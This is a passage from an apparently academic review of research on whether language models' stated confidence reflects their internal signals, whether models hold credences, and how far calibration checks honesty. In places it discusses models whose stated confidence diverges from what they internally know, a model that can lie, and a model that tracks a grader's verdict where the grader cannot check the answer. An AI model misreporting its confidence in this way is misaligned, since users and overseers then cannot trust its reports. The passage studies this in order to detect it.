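In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) used probes on three families of models with no special confidence training. In Qwen2.5 7B, one direction in the internal activity tracked how often the model answered a question correctly, with a correlation of 0.80. Another predicted the confidence it would state. The two were almost perpendicular, and Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its accuracy but its stated confidence doesn't reflect it. The angle alone is weak evidence, because two directions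 in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, and probes with perpendicular directions can still make correlated predictions. A different method of finding the directions showed modest positive alignment between them when the model rated its confidence without solving the problem.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, compared a model before and after training with a reward identical to RLCR's. Its ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while its accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%. Almost all the change in its token probabilities was at the confidence digit. In every layer, a measure of how similarly the two versions arrange their internal activity stayed close to its maximum of 1. When the researchers instead trained the model to insert a marker wherever its reasoning seemed unreliable, the later layers changed considerably.

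Guo and colleagues conclude that confidence training sharpens a signal the model already had. Their results fit that view, but the model's activity can remain highly similar overall even if training makes a small change in the part that matters. They measured the similarity at the position of the confidence digit, so their results do not show whether training changed the confidence that guides other decisions.

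Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) come closest to a before-and-after comparison with probes in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. They trained probes on the original Qwen3 8B and on a copy trained with DCPO, which rewards answers and confidence separately. The table compares each probe with the best method that did not use the model's internal activity, on 580 responses to competition mathematics problems.

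| Model | Probe AUROC | Best alternative | Probe ECE | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3 8B | 0.894 | 0.752 | 0.083 | 0.270 |
| After DCPO | 0.929 | 0.865 | 0.143 | 0.125 |

The alternatives to the probe improved much more than the probe's AUROC did, as one would expect if training mainly changed the output. But stated confidence was the best alternative only for the ECE after DCPO, and the researchers had recalibrated it. Both AUROC figures for the best alternative come from token probabilities. The researchers also warn that the probes' training questions overlapped with those used for DCPO, so similar probe results do not show that the internal signal stayed the same.

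The comparison is clearer for Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained with reinforcement learning to forecast news events. A probe had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence, but both had an AUROC of about 0.76, so the probe was no better at telling right forecasts from wrong ones. The stated numbers were too high at the top of the scale, where forecasts given 93% were right 70% of the time. A developer could probably correct much of this by replacing the high numbers with lower ones, so the result is only weak evidence that the model contained information missing from its stated confidence.

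When Sarfati and colleagues also removed or inserted news articles in the model's prompt, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated forecast 84% of the time, so the two seem to draw on much of the same information. These studies suggest that training changes the model's stated confidence more than the signal behind it. A direct test would track stated confidence, a probe's estimate and the model's choices through the same training run, which none of these studies did.

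Even a perfect probe might not measure a belief. Yamin and colleagues point out that researchers train probes on labelled outcomes, which brings in information from outside the model. A probe can show that the model contains information about correctness without showing that the model uses it.

### Do language models have credences?

All of this assumes that the model has a credence for its report to match. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that some models have credences and others do not. They note that a state can carry information without being a belief, as animal tracks in the snow do. A belief is a state that is defective if it is false. After pretraining alone, the function of a model's internal states is to predict text, including false text. Later training that rewards truthful answers can give those states the function of being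 true, and they may then count as beliefs.

Hofweber and colleagues propose measuring a model's credence by asking it "Is it the case that…?" and dividing the probability of all the ways of saying yes by the combined probability of yes and no. If a model gives 60% to yes, 20% to no and 20% to evasive replies, its credence is 0.75. They concede that this captures only "revealed belief" and would fail for a model that can lie, which is when a measure of honesty is most needed. They also acknowledge that human feedback rewards what raters believe to be true. Raters are imperfect graders, and a state that functions to win their approval has a weaker claim to be a belief.

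Keeling and Street set a higher standard, arguing that scientists who attribute credences to a model mean states of the same kind as human credences, which help cause behaviour. Probes that detect whether a statement is true make it more plausible that models have such states, but they do not settle the question, since a model with desires that happened to correlate with the truth would produce the same result.

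Keeling and Street also doubt the usual ways of measuring a model's credence. A stated number is one random draw from several the model might have written. Counting repeated answers depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours its most probable words. A model that answers yes 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 would answer yes 69% of the time at 0.5, with no change to the network. They think a temperature of 1 may be a principled choice, but they see no explanation of why the frequencies should then reveal a credence.

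The experiments on choices support the view that models have something like credences. Altering an internal signal changed how often models abstained, so the signal plays part of the causal role Keeling and Street describe. The case for a single credence behind every report and choice is much weaker. Yamin and colleagues also found that models' probabilities are often inconsistent with each other. For example, a patient's overall chance of disease should equal the average of the chances under each possible test result, weighted by how likely each result is. The models' probabilities usually deviated from this average by more than an ordinary statistical model's did.

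### Calibration as a partial check on honesty

Anyone with a record of forecasts and outcomes can check calibration without settling whether models have beliefs. A model that routinely overstated its confidence would fail the check, whether or not it did so to please users. For many purposes, the check is also enough. A user deciding whether to verify an answer needs to know how often answers like it are right, and a calibrated number that separates good answers from bad ones provides that even if it doesn't correspond to any inner state.

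Calibration can be checked only on questions whose answers become known, and some never do. We may never learn whether a program contains a flaw that no reviewer has found, or whether a policy the government rejected would have worked. A record of 10,000 calibrated answers is evidence that the next one is calibrated only if the model produces it in the same way. In the code example from Friedl and colleagues, a model that predicts the engineer's verdict would have a perfect record on everything the engineer can judge, but that record would not support its answers about what the engineer can't judge.

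Developers can narrow this gap by testing models on questions that the usual graders would get wrong but whose answers someone else knows, such as code with deliberately hidden faults. For questions that nobody can answer, developers can still check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other and whether its decisions shift as its stated probability rises. A model could pass both checks and still be wrong.
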